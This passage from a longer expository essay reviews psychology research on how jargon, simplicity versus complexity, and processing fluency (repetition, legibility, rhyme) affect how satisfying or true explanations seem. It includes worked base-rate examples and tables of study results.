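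In Study 4, 421 other people rated these explanations. Cruz and Lombrozo had predicted in their preregistration that writers who had read jargon would overestimate the quality of their own explanations. Instead, writers underestimated it in every condition. The researchers also assessed calibration by checking whether writers who expected higher ratings received them. The table shows the correlations between expected and actual ratings.

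| What the writer read and wrote | Expected before writing | Expected after writing |
|---|---|---|
| Read a plain explanation | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Read jargon but used none | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Read jargon and used some | 0.16 | 0.21 |

Only the correlation of 0.06 was too small to distinguish from zero. Cruz and Lombrozo conclude that people who read jargon and failed to reproduce it were uniquely uncalibrated until they tried to explain. The evidence that they were unique is thin, because a rough test of whether 0.06 is lower than the other two correlations in its column gives *p* values of about 0.08 and 0.2. The analysis was also exploratory. The evidence that writing an explanation improved calibration is firmer, since the correlations rose significantly both for these people and for those who had read a plain explanation. Even the highest correlation, 0.30, accounts for only nine percent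 of the variation in ratings.

The raters in Study 4 were also laypeople. They scored explanations that kept the jargon 0.92 points higher than those written after a plain original. Explanations that dropped the jargon did not score significantly higher than those written after a plain original. Better writers may have been more likely to keep the jargon, or the jargon may have impressed the raters as it had the first group of readers. A well-calibrated writer in this study was therefore good at predicting which explanations other laypeople would like, and a chemist might not consider those explanations correct.

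### Is it reasonable to trust a word one doesn't know?

Cruz and Lombrozo call these ratings inflated but don't conclude that the people who gave them were irrational. A reader may know that they don't understand "base excision repair" and still expect that someone does. The term is then a placeholder for knowledge the reader could get from an expert. It also gives the reader something to look up, which "changes in the replication of bladder cells" hardly does. Scientists use terms to refer to real processes, so a reader who assumes that a term in an explanation is relevant will often be right.

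Their first three experiments give this defence some support. After reading jargon, people were more inclined to ask an expert before deciding whether the explanation was true. Cruz and Lombrozo regard this as arguably beneficial, because most laypeople are badly placed to decide alone. *The effect of jargon on perceptions of explanation quality*, their earlier summary of the same experiments, listed this deference among jargon's detrimental effects. Whether it is beneficial or detrimental depends on whether the reader can reach an expert and whether the original explanation was any good.

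The evidence linking plain language to overconfidence also is weaker than it once looked. Studies by Lisa Scharrer and colleagues found that easy texts make laypeople more willing to rely on their own judgment of a scientific claim. Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks (2025), in *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science*, tested 1,192 people using a text with varying amounts of jargon and could not reproduce such harms. Avoiding jargon did not make the author seem less expert, and it made the author seem more honest and better intentioned.

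The strongest evidence against the defence comes from Study 3B, in which participants who had read jargon expected to explain the matter better themselves. They would have had no reason to expect this if they had treated the terms as references to other people's knowledge. They seem to have credited themselves with some of that knowledge, much as people in *Your Understanding Is My Understanding* did when they heard that scientists understood a phenomenon.

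Children find it even harder to distinguish what an expert knows from what a learner can gain from the expert's explanation. *Jargon Jinx* asked people to judge teachers explaining how to repair an unfamiliar mechanism. Children aged six to nine did not recognise that jargon may show expertise and still be useless to a student.

Misplaced satisfaction can also affect what people do next. Liquin and Lombrozo (2022), in *Motivated to learn*, found that explanations satisfy people partly because they think they are learning, whether or not they are. That may lead them to keep asking questions that make them feel informed, or to stop asking once they feel they know enough. In three studies of mock jurors, *The Message or the Messenger* found that jurors who were more satisfied with an expert's explanation were more likely to reach a verdict consistent with the expert's testimony. Satisfaction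 predicted verdicts better than the expert's education, experience or gender. The third study varied several features of the explanation to make it more or less satisfying, so it does not show whether jargon alone would change a verdict.

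## Do people prefer simple explanations or detailed ones?

Readers in Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments may have liked the complete explanations partly for their length. Yet Occam's razor, the old principle that one should not assume more than an explanation needs, favours the explanation with fewer causes. Experiments have found that people follow this principle when judging diagnoses, sometimes too far, but like explanations with more causes and more words for everyday questions.

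In a 1993 study by the psychologists Read and Marcus-Newhall, people preferred an explanation with one cause to an explanation with three. They were told about a woman named Cheryl who felt tired, had gained weight and had an upset stomach. People preferred the explanation that she was pregnant, which accounted for all three symptoms, to the explanation that she had mononucleosis, had stopped exercising and had caught a stomach virus, which each accounted for one. Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2021) describe the study in *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Symptom Checker*.

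Lombrozo (2007) pointed out in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* that people may have preferred pregnancy to three separate causes because it was more probable, rather than because it was simpler. If the three causes are independent and each has a probability of 1 in 10, the probability of all three is 1 in 1,000. A pregnancy with a probability of 1 in 100 would still be ten times as likely. Read and Marcus-Newhall had also asked people how probable each cause was, and the three separate causes together always came out less probable than the single one.

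### One alien disease or two?

Lombrozo separated simplicity from probability by inventing diseases and controlling how common they were. Participants played a doctor on the planet Zorg whose alien patient, Treda, had sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms, Morad's disease causes only sore minttels, and a Humel infection causes only spots. Participants chose the explanation they found most satisfying, such as Tritchet's syndrome alone or the other two diseases together.

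When participants didn't know how common the diseases were, 96 percent chose the single disease that caused both symptoms. In the next experiment, 144 students also learned how many of the 750 aliens had each disease. The single disease always affected 50 aliens, while the numbers for the other two diseases varied between groups of students. In the most extreme case, those two affected 610 and 620 aliens, so about 504 aliens would have both by chance (610/750 × 620/750 × 750), ten times as many as had the single disease.

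In a third experiment, 108 students saw pictures of individual aliens with and without each disease instead of reading the totals. The table compares their choices with those of the students who read the totals.

| Odds of the single disease against the pair | Chance of the single disease implied by the odds | Chose it after reading totals | Chose it after seeing cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 1 | 94% | 94% | 96% |
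| 9 to 10 | 47% | 89% | 59% |
| 1 to 2 | 33% | 67% | 56% |
| 1 to 10 | 9% | 39% | 41% |

Students used the base rates. In both experiments, the share choosing the single disease fell by 55 percentage points from the top row to the bottom. But they also leaned towards the single disease, and Lombrozo estimated how strongly by comparing their choices with the chances in the second column. Students who read the totals behaved as if, before they took the base rates into account, the single disease was about four times as likely as the pair (95 percent confidence interval 2.3 to 6), so the pair had to be roughly four times as likely before half of them would choose it. For students who saw individual cases, the factor was about two.

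Lim and Oppenheimer (2020), in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, put the threshold much higher, writing that people switched to the complex explanation only when it was at least ten times as probable. But ten was the highest ratio Lombrozo tested, and about 60 percent of the students chose the complex explanation at that ratio.

### What the simpler diagnosis costs

Suppose a patient has two symptoms. One disease causes both and affects 1 person in 500. Two other diseases cause one symptom each, occur independently, and each affect 1 person in 10. The chance of having both common diseases is 1/10 × 1/10, or 1 in 100, so the pair is five times as likely as the single disease.

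Among 10,000 people, 20 have the single disease and 100 have the pair. If the diseases always cause their symptoms and nothing else does, about 120 people have both symptoms. A doctor who prefers one cause and always diagnoses the single disease would misdiagnose about 100 of them, 80 more than a doctor who always diagnoses the pair. Those 100 patients would be treated for a disease they don't have and not for the two they do have.

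Lombrozo's estimates imply that about half of people would still choose the single disease when two diseases are five times as likely. If 120 people each diagnosed a different patient, about 60 would be correct on average, compared with 100 if everyone chose two diseases.

The calculation depends on the two common diseases being independent. If both are more frequent among smokers, for example, more than 1 person in 100 will have both, which makes the single disease even less likely by comparison. A doctor might still sensibly test for the single disease first because it is dangerous and the test is cheap, but those reasons don't make the disease more likely.

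### Why do people choose the less likely explanation?

Lombrozo's fourth experiment suggests that people who find the single disease more satisfying do not realize that the pair is likelier. It used odds of two to three, which made the pair somewhat likelier. When she told students how many aliens had both diseases, only 17 percent chose the single one, compared with 61 percent of those who had read only the separate base rates in the earlier experiment. When she instead asked for the "most likely" explanation and left out that number, 46 percent chose the single disease, which was not significantly different from 61 percent.

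Students therefore seem to have relied on simplicity because they had not worked out how common the pair was. Most of them could have done so, since 69 percent of those in the second experiment correctly solved a maths problem that required the same calculation. About half the students in that experiment said they chose their explanation because it was more probable, including some who had chosen the less probable one. In Lipton's terms, the students were using loveliness as a guide to likeliness.

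The choice may also affect what people remember. Among students who saw individual cases, those who chose the single disease when the pair was twice as likely estimated that 19 percent of aliens had that disease, compared with 8 percent among those who chose the pair. The true figure was just under 7 percent.

Bonawitz and Lombrozo (2012), in *Occam's Rattle*, tested 64 preschool children and 64 adults with a toy that had a light and a fan. A red chip turned on the light, a green chip turned on the fan, and a blue chip turned on both. After counting the chips with each participant, the experimenter pretended to knock over the bag and said that one or two chips had probably fallen into the toy. The light and the fan had both come on, and the experimenter asked which chip or chips had fallen in.

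In one experiment, children leaned towards explanations with a single cause but also took probability into account. When one blue chip was as likely a cause as a red and a green chip together, eight children said blue and one said red and green. The other seven gave different answers, such as blue and red. When the pair was six times as likely, five children said blue and ten named the pair. A second experiment used different colours and a mechanical claw that drew the chips. When the odds were equal, the children leaned less strongly towards the single chip, with ten naming it and five naming the pair.

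The adults showed no preference for a single cause, the blue chip, over two causes, the red and green chips. When the two explanations were equally likely, 10 of 16 adults chose the red and green chips, and when the pair was six times as likely, 15 of 16 did. They had just counted the chips and could see that few were blue, so they may not have needed to calculate the odds. The colours may also have helped, since the red chip lit a red bulb and the green chip turned a green fan.

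Asking children to explain something may strengthen their preference for a single cause. Walker, Bonawitz and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of explaining on children's preference for simpler hypotheses*, showed 180 children two sick carrots. Both grew in red soil, but one was near a broken sprinkler and the other was in the shade. Five-year-olds who had to explain why the carrots were sick tended to predict that carrots in red soil elsewhere would be sick too, but those who only had to say whether the carrots were healthy or sick did not. Six-year-olds favoured the soil as the cause in both groups, and four-year-olds did so in neither.

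Some newer work suggests that the preference for simplicity may have little to do with explanation. Neuroscience News' *Why We’re Wired to Love Simple Solutions* reports seven preregistered experiments in which 2,820 people judged simple and complex methods of producing an outcome, either as explanations of why it happened or as ways to bring it about. People preferred the simple methods in both cases, perhaps because they like to reach goals efficiently. Once they had statistical information about the causes, the preference often shrank and reversed. *Re-Evaluating the Role of Simplicity in Explanation Evaluations* reports that the bias changed as people saw more scenarios of the same kind, even though the number of causes stayed the same. This suggests that people may prefer explanations that are easy to process over ones with few causes.

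*Inside Ockham's Razor* examines another possible influence, which is that people may overlook causes an explanation doesn't mention. "The patient has the single disease" can mean that she has at least that disease, or that she has that disease and no other. In the example above, only about 16 of the 20 people with the single disease have neither of the common ones, so the second reading is true less often. The psychologist Thalia Vrantsidis told Neuroscience News that people can avoid some errors by considering unmentioned causes and asking whether several factors are at work.

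### Do people count every cause?

Lombrozo measured simplicity by the number of causes in an explanation. Pacer and Lombrozo (2017), in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, proposed that people count only the causes the explanation leaves unexplained. Suppose Billy is tired and has lost weight because he has insomnia and a poor appetite. Both causes are unexplained. If depression caused both the insomnia and the poor appetite, the explanation has three causes, but only the depression is unexplained.

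Pacer and Lombrozo again used alien diseases to find out which kind of simplicity people prefer. In one version, an alien's symptoms came from two diseases, and either an underlying disease had caused both or they had arisen separately. 83 percent of the people who read this version chose the explanation with the underlying disease, although it contained more causes. In the other version, the symptoms came from one disease, which might itself have been caused by an underlying disease. Both explanations then had one unexplained cause, and people split almost evenly, with 44 percent choosing the longer one.

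Only 36 people remained in this experiment after nearly half of those recruited failed comprehension questions. A second experiment, with 291 people, gave a similar result. It also showed participants how often the diseases occurred together, so an assumption about probability could not easily explain their choices. When the two diseases could share an underlying cause, people behaved as if that explanation had started out about twice as likely as the alternative. This is close to Lombrozo's estimate for students who saw individual cases.

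However, people did not describe their preference this way. In the second experiment, 25 participants mentioned simplicity when justifying their choice, and 22 of them were defending the explanation with fewer causes in total. People seem to call an explanation simple when it has few causes, even though they tend to prefer one that leaves less unexplained.

Pacer and Lombrozo suggest that knowing underlying causes helps people predict and change several things at once. Treating Billy's depression, for example, might improve both his sleep and his appetite. In line with this, participants chose the underlying disease more often when it was more strongly linked to the other two. But the preference also distorted their memory. People who chose the underlying disease when the evidence didn't favour it overestimated how many cases had supported it, especially if they chose an explanation before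 giving their estimate.

### More causes and more words

In 2017, Jeffrey Zemla, Steven Sloman and two colleagues reported a study of explanations that people had written for one another, mostly on the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Improbable Research's *People’s preferences for complex explanations (new study)* (2017) quotes their finding that explanations people rated as more complex also received higher ratings for quality, with a correlation of 0.49. The researchers had expected people to prefer simple explanations. The reported *p* value of 0.03 implies that the correlation is based on only about 20 explanations. People who write complex explanations on a popular forum may also know more about the subject.

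Zemla and colleagues therefore ran a more controlled experiment, described in the Psychonomic Society's *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation*. People read either one of two possible causes or both together, and they preferred explanations that gave both. Lim and Oppenheimer give the example of why China's population had not fallen after 35 years of the one-child policy. One explanation was that the policy exempted ethnic minorities and rural populations, and the other was that people were living longer and wealthier couples could pay the fine.

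Exemptions from the policy and longer lives can both keep a population from falling, and neither accounts for the whole result, so someone who mentions only one of them has probably left something out. The alien diseases are different because Tritchet's syndrome alone can produce both of Treda's symptoms. Once a doctor has diagnosed it, there is nothing left for the other diseases to explain.

Lim and Oppenheimer proposed that people want an explanation to be as complex as the event it explains. In their first study, 286 people read about events such as a fictional university's very good year, with either one or three signs of success. On a nine-point complexity scale, people expected a satisfying explanation to rate 5.59 when there were three signs and 4.95 when there was one. In another study, 253 people expected more complex explanations when a university had received both good and bad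 news than when its news was all good or all bad. The amount of news was the same, so length could not account for the difference.

The evidence is less clear about which explanations satisfy people once they read them. In the third study, 523 people rated explanations that earlier participants had written. Each additional point of complexity, on a ten-point scale, raised satisfaction by 0.52 points for complex events and by 0.24 for simple ones. This only partly supports the idea that people prefer explanations that match the complexity of the event, because they liked more complex explanations even of simple events. The more complex explanations may also have been better in other ways. Since the events were invented, nobody could say which explanations were right.

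In Lim and Oppenheimer's study, ratings of complexity mostly reflected detail. For the explanations people wrote, complexity ratings correlated at 0.87 with word count but only 0.45 with the number of causes. People wrote an average of 31 words about the complex events and 26 about the simple ones, but gave about 1.3 causes for both, so they said more about each cause. Length or detail may also have influenced the complexity ratings behind Zemla and colleagues' first result.

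Length alone can make explanations more appealing, as Weisberg and colleagues found in 2015 when they padded explanations of psychological findings. Longer answers from AI systems also tend to make users more confident.

However, explanations are often longer because they include something useful. Lim and Oppenheimer cite O'Keefe's reviews of persuasion research, which found that people prefer arguments that name their sources, give figures and refute opposing views. These additions make an argument longer, but readers can often use them to check it. Readers who prefer longer explanations will therefore choose some that are better and some that are only padded.

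When judging everyday explanations, people also consider who is giving them. Zemla and colleagues found that perceived expertise was related to how good an explanation seemed. *The contributions of explanation simplicity and source expertise to evaluations of disagreeing explanations* (Harsch and Kendeou, 2025) reports three experiments in which participants read pairs of scientific explanations that disagreed. The researchers varied how simple each explanation was, how expert its source was and how noticeable these features were. This design can test whether readers prefer a simple explanation from someone with little expertise to a complex one from an expert. The researchers also examined what readers thought had caused the disagreement and how curious it made them.

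### Prior probability and fit

Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, offer an account that covers both preferences. They distinguish an explanation's prior probability, which is how likely it was before anyone saw the evidence, from its fit, which is how strongly one would expect the evidence if the explanation were true. Bayes' theorem combines the two. For a single cause *A*, a pair of causes *B* and *C*, and evidence *E*,

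*P(A | E) / P(B,C | E) = [P(A) / P(B,C)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B,C)]*.

The first ratio on the right compares the prior probabilities and the second compares the fit.

In their example, a plane crashed because either the landing system failed or both the wings and the engine did. If each failure has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and they are independent, a landing system failure is 1,000 times as likely as the other two failures together. That ratio stays the same if both explanations would certainly lead to a crash. But it changes if black smoke came from the engine before the crash. A crash with smoke might have a probability of only 1 in 10,000 if the landing system failed, but be certain if the wings and engine failed. Multiplying 1,000 by 1/10,000 gives 1/10, so the pair is now ten times as likely as the single cause.

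People rarely know such numbers. Johnson and colleagues propose that they instead take simplicity as a sign of higher prior probability and complexity as a sign of better fit, and their first study found direct evidence of both. In earlier work on drawing curves through data points, people thought complex curves came closer to the points even when they came no closer than simple ones, so the cue to fit can mislead people too.

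Circumstances affect which cue has more influence. In Lombrozo's study, the diseases always caused their symptoms, so one disease fitted the evidence as well as two did, and the explanations differed only in prior probability. Johnson and colleagues found a weaker preference for simplicity when causes produced their effects only some of the time, and also when people explained social events rather than physical ones. People generally expect social events to have many causes, which is often reasonable. As the Psychonomic Society's *Is simplicity always desirable in an explanation?* points out, explanations of many behaviours have to include both genes and environment.

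Whether people prefer simple explanations also depends on how the causes combine. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, Liquin and Lombrozo had 544 adults read a simple and a complex explanation. People preferred the simple one most strongly when one cause or two could explain two separate effects, as in the alien experiments. The preference was modest when two causes had to act together to produce one effect. People preferred the complex explanation when either of its two causes would have been enough alone, perhaps because they thought two such causes made the effect more certain.

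Woodcock and colleagues give another reason for caution about applying the alien experiments to medicine. Researchers invent diseases so that participants can't rely on what they already know, but patients do rely on it. When Woodcock and colleagues showed 750 people a simulated symptom checker, the type of explanation made no significant difference to trust in a diagnosis of migraine, which many people know about. There was a hint of a difference for temporal arteritis, a rarer condition that affects the arteries, but it was not significant either.

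### When is the simpler explanation the better bet?

If a single cause has probability *a* and two independent causes have probabilities *b* and *c*, the single cause is initially more likely than the two together when *a* is greater than *b × c*. For example, a person is 20 times as likely to have a disease that affects 1 person in 500 as to have two independent diseases that each affect 1 in 100. The single disease is about as likely as two that each affect 1 in 22, and a fifth as likely as two that each affect 1 in 10.

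Preferring an explanation with one disease over one with two is therefore reasonable when all the candidate diseases are rare. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) suggest that people may assume diseases are rare, and so that having one is generally more likely than having two. This assumption fails for common conditions. An older person with sore knees and poor sleep is more likely to have two common conditions than one rare disease that causes both symptoms.

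Simplicity also helps when people fit an explanation to limited evidence. An explanation with many adjustable parts can match accidental features of the cases someone has seen and then predict new cases badly. For example, a person who blames a different cause for their headache each day can account for a whole week of headaches but has little idea what to expect the next week.

Adding detail about a mechanism is different from adding independent causes, because each step can explain the one before it. If an explanation of why ice floats adds that water molecules form an open lattice when they freeze, it gets longer but leaves less unexplained. People can therefore want this kind of detail and also want few unexplained causes without contradicting themselves.

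But every added detail is another claim that could be false. Lombrozo recalls an experiment in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people how likely the United States was to break off diplomatic relations with the Soviet Union. People gave a higher probability when the description also included a Soviet invasion of Poland. A break after an invasion can't be more probable than a break for any reason, but the invasion made the story easier to believe. An explanation with more steps can likewise seem more convincing even though it is less likely to be correct in every step.

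Patients choosing between one disease and two will seldom know the base rates, and knowing the rate of each disease separately may not be enough. Many of Lombrozo's students had those rates and still chose the less likely explanation. Knowing how many aliens had both diseases helped far more. A doctor could help a patient in the same way by saying that for every person with the rare disease, five have both of the common ones.

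## Does an explanation that is easy to read seem truer?

Explanations with fewer causes are often easier to take in, which may be part of why simple explanations appeal to people. Psychologists call the ease with which people read and take in a text its processing fluency. *Fluency, prediction and motivation* distinguishes perceptual fluency, such as how easily a reader makes out the letters, from conceptual fluency, which concerns the meaning. For example, pale grey print lowers perceptual fluency, while an argument that is hard to follow lowers conceptual fluency.

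Ease of reading is thought to affect judgment in three steps. First, a reader finds a sentence easy to read. Second, the reader attributes that ease to what the sentence claims, because the real cause isn't obvious. It may be the typeface, or that the reader saw the same sentence yesterday. Third, the reader interprets the feeling according to the question they have in mind, so the same feeling can make a claim seem familiar, true or well argued. According to *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, people are more sensitive to such feelings than to where they come from. But the feeling can be informative, since a coherent argument is easier to follow than an incoherent one.

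If this account is right, readers who notice another cause for the difficulty should stop judging the text worse for it. Oppenheimer tested this in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (2006), using application essays for graduate study in English. In one experiment, 51 Stanford students read an essay in either an ordinary font or a hard-to-read one. The questions were in the same font as the essay, so that students would not think the applicant had chosen it. Students who read the hard font rated the applicant's intelligence at 4.04 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.50 for the ordinary font.

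In another experiment, Oppenheimer gave some of 27 students copies printed when the department's printer was low on toner. These students could easily see why the faint, streaky text was hard to read, and they rated the applicant as more intelligent than students with clear copies did (5.0 compared with 4.0). Oppenheimer concluded that they had tried to allow for the bad print and had overcorrected. With so few students, the size of this reversal is very uncertain.

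### Hearing it again

Repetition is the best-studied way of making a statement easier to process. Lynn Hasher and her colleagues reported in 1977 that people found repeated statements more believable than new ones, whether or not the statements were true. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. *That's just like, your opinion, man* describes how people in the experiment judged statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. One false statement was that divorce is found only in technically advanced societies.

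In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Fazio and colleagues (2015) found evidence that repetition can sway even people who know the answer, because they still tend to rely on how easy a statement is to process. *A Simple Method for Comparing Complex Models* describes their second experiment, in which 39 people judged 176 statements. Half were about things most people know, such as which ocean is the largest, and half were about obscure matters, such as Billy the Kid's last name. Half the statements had appeared in an earlier phase. Someone may know that the Pacific is the largest ocean and still find it slightly easier to accept that the Atlantic is, after seeing that claim before.

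*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. An earlier review had found that 96 percent of studies reported significant results, which is suspiciously high, and small studies did tend to report larger effects. After correcting for this, Ye and colleagues estimated that repetition raises truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). Many of the results lacked statistics that they had to fill in, but other ways of filling them in gave estimates between 0.35 and 0.44.

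What happens when people first meet a statement makes a large difference:

| At the first exposure | Effect of repetition, in standard deviations | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| People only read or heard the statement | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 |
| People did an unrelated task with it | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 |
| People judged whether it was true | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 |
| Something indicated that it was true | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.88 |
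| Something indicated that it was false | −0.18 | −0.33 to −0.03 |

These averages come from different sets of studies, but signs of falsehood and judging truth still reduced the effect when Ye and colleagues adjusted for other features. The benefit of judging truth at the start seems to fade after about two days. A general warning that some statements were false made no detectable difference, perhaps because readers still didn't know which ones to doubt.

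The effect was smaller for news headlines (0.17) than for ordinary statements such as trivia (0.41). The evidence is less clear for wildly implausible claims. Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, list highly implausible statements among those that repetition makes more believable, but Ye and colleagues cite studies in which repetition did not reliably make extremely implausible statements more believable.

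Repetition raised truth ratings by 0.46 standard deviations for true statements and 0.33 for false ones, a difference that was not significant after adjustment. Repetition mainly changes response bias, making people more willing to accept any statement they have encountered before.

### Clear print and rhyme

Repetition also gives people a memory of the statement, so its effect may not be due to ease alone. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) varied ease without repeating anything. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which were easier to read, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. Students judged the harder-to-read statements true at about the rate expected from guessing, and the easier ones significantly more often. But the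 difference was small, about 0.13 standard deviations.

The idea that easy-to-read statements seem truer has not held up well. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two online studies, one of them preregistered, in which people read high-contrast statements faster but did not judge them true more often. An unexpected switch from hard-to-read to easy-to-read statements made no difference either, although earlier researchers had thought that a surprising change in ease would matter most. A meta-analysis combining these studies with published ones suggested that the effect of contrast may be less robust than people had thought. *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* (2026) likewise describes the results for visual contrast as mixed, but it describes the effect of repetition as very robust.

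Legibility may be too weak a cue to affect how true an explanation seems. *Truth Is in the Mind, but Beauty Is in the Eye* (Vogel, Silva and colleagues) cites research in which ease of understanding influenced truth judgments more than ease of seeing did. Readers may also ignore a weak cue when they have a better one. In the first experiment of *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, whether a statement came from an expert or a layperson affected how true people thought it was, but adding a picture, which presumably made the statement easier to process, had no effect.

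Rhyme changes how a sentence sounds while leaving its meaning nearly the same. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000), in *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)*, asked people how accurately various aphorisms described human behaviour. People rated "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" as more accurate than "What sobriety conceals, alcohol unmasks".

Familiar sayings would have made a poor test, since people might reasonably suppose that a saying has survived because there is some truth in it. In an earlier paper, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999) noted that students thought "opposites attract" more accurate than an unfamiliar sentence with the same meaning, even though the equally well-known "birds of a feather flock together" says the opposite. The American Scholar's *If It Talks Like the Truth* explains that the researchers therefore chose 30 rhyming aphorisms that participants did not know,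 such as "Caution and measure will win you treasure", and replaced the last word with a synonym.

The synonyms may sometimes have been slightly worse words, but the advantage of rhyme shrank when the researchers cautioned people to distinguish an aphorism's poetic qualities from its meaning. That fits the low-toner result, since people relied less on ease once they had another explanation for it. There is still far less evidence for the effect of rhyme than for the effect of repetition.

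### Does difficulty make readers think harder?

If ease makes people accept things, difficulty might make them more careful. In 2007 Adam Alter and three colleagues gave 40 Princeton students three trick questions, including the bat-and-ball problem. Students who read the questions in a hard-to-read font answered 2.45 correctly on average, compared with 1.90 for students who read them in a normal font. The finding appeared in at least three bestselling books, and it implied that publishers could make readers more critical by making text slightly harder to read.

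Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don’t Help People Solve Math Problems*, combined that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it. Among 7,367 people, the average was 1.43 correct answers with the normal font and 1.42 with the hard-to-read one. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.06 fewer correct answers with the hard-to-read font to 0.05 more, so even a modest benefit is very unlikely. Of the 17 experiments, only the original found a significant improvement.

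The original result came entirely from one question, about how long 100 machines take to make 100 widgets. Sixteen of the 20 students given the hard-to-read font solved it, but only four of the 20 given the normal font did. In another sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved it. If half of the original normal-font group had also solved it, the *p* value would have been 0.36.

Meyer and colleagues also looked for a benefit among the most able people and found none. The hard-to-read font slowed people down slightly, from about 50 seconds to 53, but they may have spent the extra time making out the words.

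At that time they thought hard-to-read fonts might still help memory, but later work gives little support for this. *Recognition of Studied Words in Perceptual Disfluent Sans Forgetica Font* describes a meta-analysis of 25 articles with 3,135 participants, which found no effect on recall (−0.01 standard deviations). In *Disfluent Difficulties Are Not Desirable Difficulties*, Taylor, Sanson and colleagues also found no memory improvement from Sans Forgetica, a font designed to be hard to read so that people would remember the text better.

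### From statements to whole explanations

A trivia statement takes a few seconds to read and gives the reader little to judge it by. With an explanation, the reader can also judge whether the parts support each other. Ease of reading may therefore matter less for explanations, or it may matter more because a difficult passage takes real effort. Research on repetition provides little evidence for either possibility, because most of it tested ordinary statements. Of the 366 results that Ye and colleagues combined, 309 came from such statements, 43 from headlines and 12 from claims such as opinions.

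Repetition evidently doesn't have to be word for word to make a statement seem truer, which matters because people usually hear an explanation again in different words. In one of their comparisons, repeating only the gist of a statement raised truth ratings by 0.63 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for repeating it word for word. However, the difference was not significant after adjustment, and only 16 results concerned gist.

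Oppenheimer's other three experiments used longer passages. He had asked 110 Stanford undergraduates about their writing, and 86 percent admitted they had used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. To test whether this works, he took extracts from six application essays and replaced every noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym in a word processor's thesaurus. In a milder version, he replaced only every third one. Each of 71 students read one extract, decided whether to admit the applicant and rated their confidence in the decision. He combined the two answers into a score from −7 to +7. The original extracts averaged 0.67, the milder versions −0.17 and the most complex −2.1.

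Words substituted from a thesaurus can be wrong, so he also compared two published translations of a paragraph by Descartes. The 39 students rated the author of the simpler translation as more intelligent, whether they knew it was Descartes (6.5 against 5.6 out of 7) or not (4.7 against 4.0). In the third experiment, 85 students read part of a sociology dissertation abstract. Replacing its long words with shorter ones raised the author's rated intelligence from 4.26 to 4.80, even though some of the substitutes could have been wrong here too.

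Oppenheimer called the effect extremely robust, which overstates the evidence. On ordinary two-sided tests, the main comparisons in these three experiments and the one with the hard font give *p* values of about 0.09, 0.06, 0.05 and 0.10. All four results are in the same direction, so the effect may well be real, but its size is uncertain. Students were also judging the writer, and a reader may find a writer pompous without doubting what they say.

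The first of these experiments is one of the few that varied both ease of reading and quality. Complex wording appeared to lower ratings of better and worse essays alike, which would again be a change in response bias. But each of the 18 versions had only about four readers, too few to show whether complexity also made it harder to tell good essays from bad ones.

Other studies of longer texts mostly examine effects other than perceived truth. In 2017, *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency* found 30 experiments on ease of processing, only five related to health care. In one of the 30, people who read exercise instructions in an unclear font expected the exercise to take more time and skill, and were less willing to do it. *Demotivated, but still attentive* (2025) reports that a hard-to-read font made people less motivated but did not change how well they understood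 a text or how often their minds wandered. Poor legibility may therefore do more to stop people reading an explanation than to make them disbelieve it.

### Why jargon can be hard to read and still satisfying

Whether a difficult word makes a text seem better or worse depends on what the word appears to add. In Oppenheimer's essays, the long synonyms replaced words the reader already knew, so they made the text harder to read without adding information. A term such as "base excision repair" also takes effort to read, but it can seem to supply a missing step. This fits Cruz and Lombrozo's finding that jargon raised satisfaction only with circular explanations.

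Readers' beliefs about why a text is difficult probably matter as well. Oppenheimer suggested that his results would reverse if people came to think that difficult writing comes from more intelligent authors. Many readers may already believe something like this about science. Someone who struggles with a paragraph on DNA repair can blame the subject, much as the students blamed the toner, and not think less of the explanation. Oppenheimer also pointed out that experts find their own field's jargon easy, and that a long word is sometimes the most precise one.

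### When is ease good evidence?

The experiments described so far were designed to make ease a source of error. The researchers chose which statements to repeat without regard to whether they were true, so repetition carried no information about truth. Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach argued in 2010 that repetition usually does carry such information outside the laboratory. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* sets out the reasoning. People tend to choose trustworthy company and reliable news sources, so most of what they hear may be true. If so, a statement they have heard before is more likely to be true than a new one, and the ease that comes from having heard it is legitimate evidence that it is true.

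Suppose 1,000 health claims are in circulation, half of them true, and a reader has seen 100 of them. Later the reader sees a claim picked at random from the 1,000.

| True claims among the 100 already met | Chance that a familiar claim is true | Chance that an unfamiliar claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80% | 47% |
| 50 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 20% | 53% |

A reader with good sources has come across 16 percent of the true claims (80 of 500) and 4 percent of the false ones (20 of 500), so familiarity is a sign that a claim is true. With bad sources, the figures are reversed, and familiar claims are more likely to be false.

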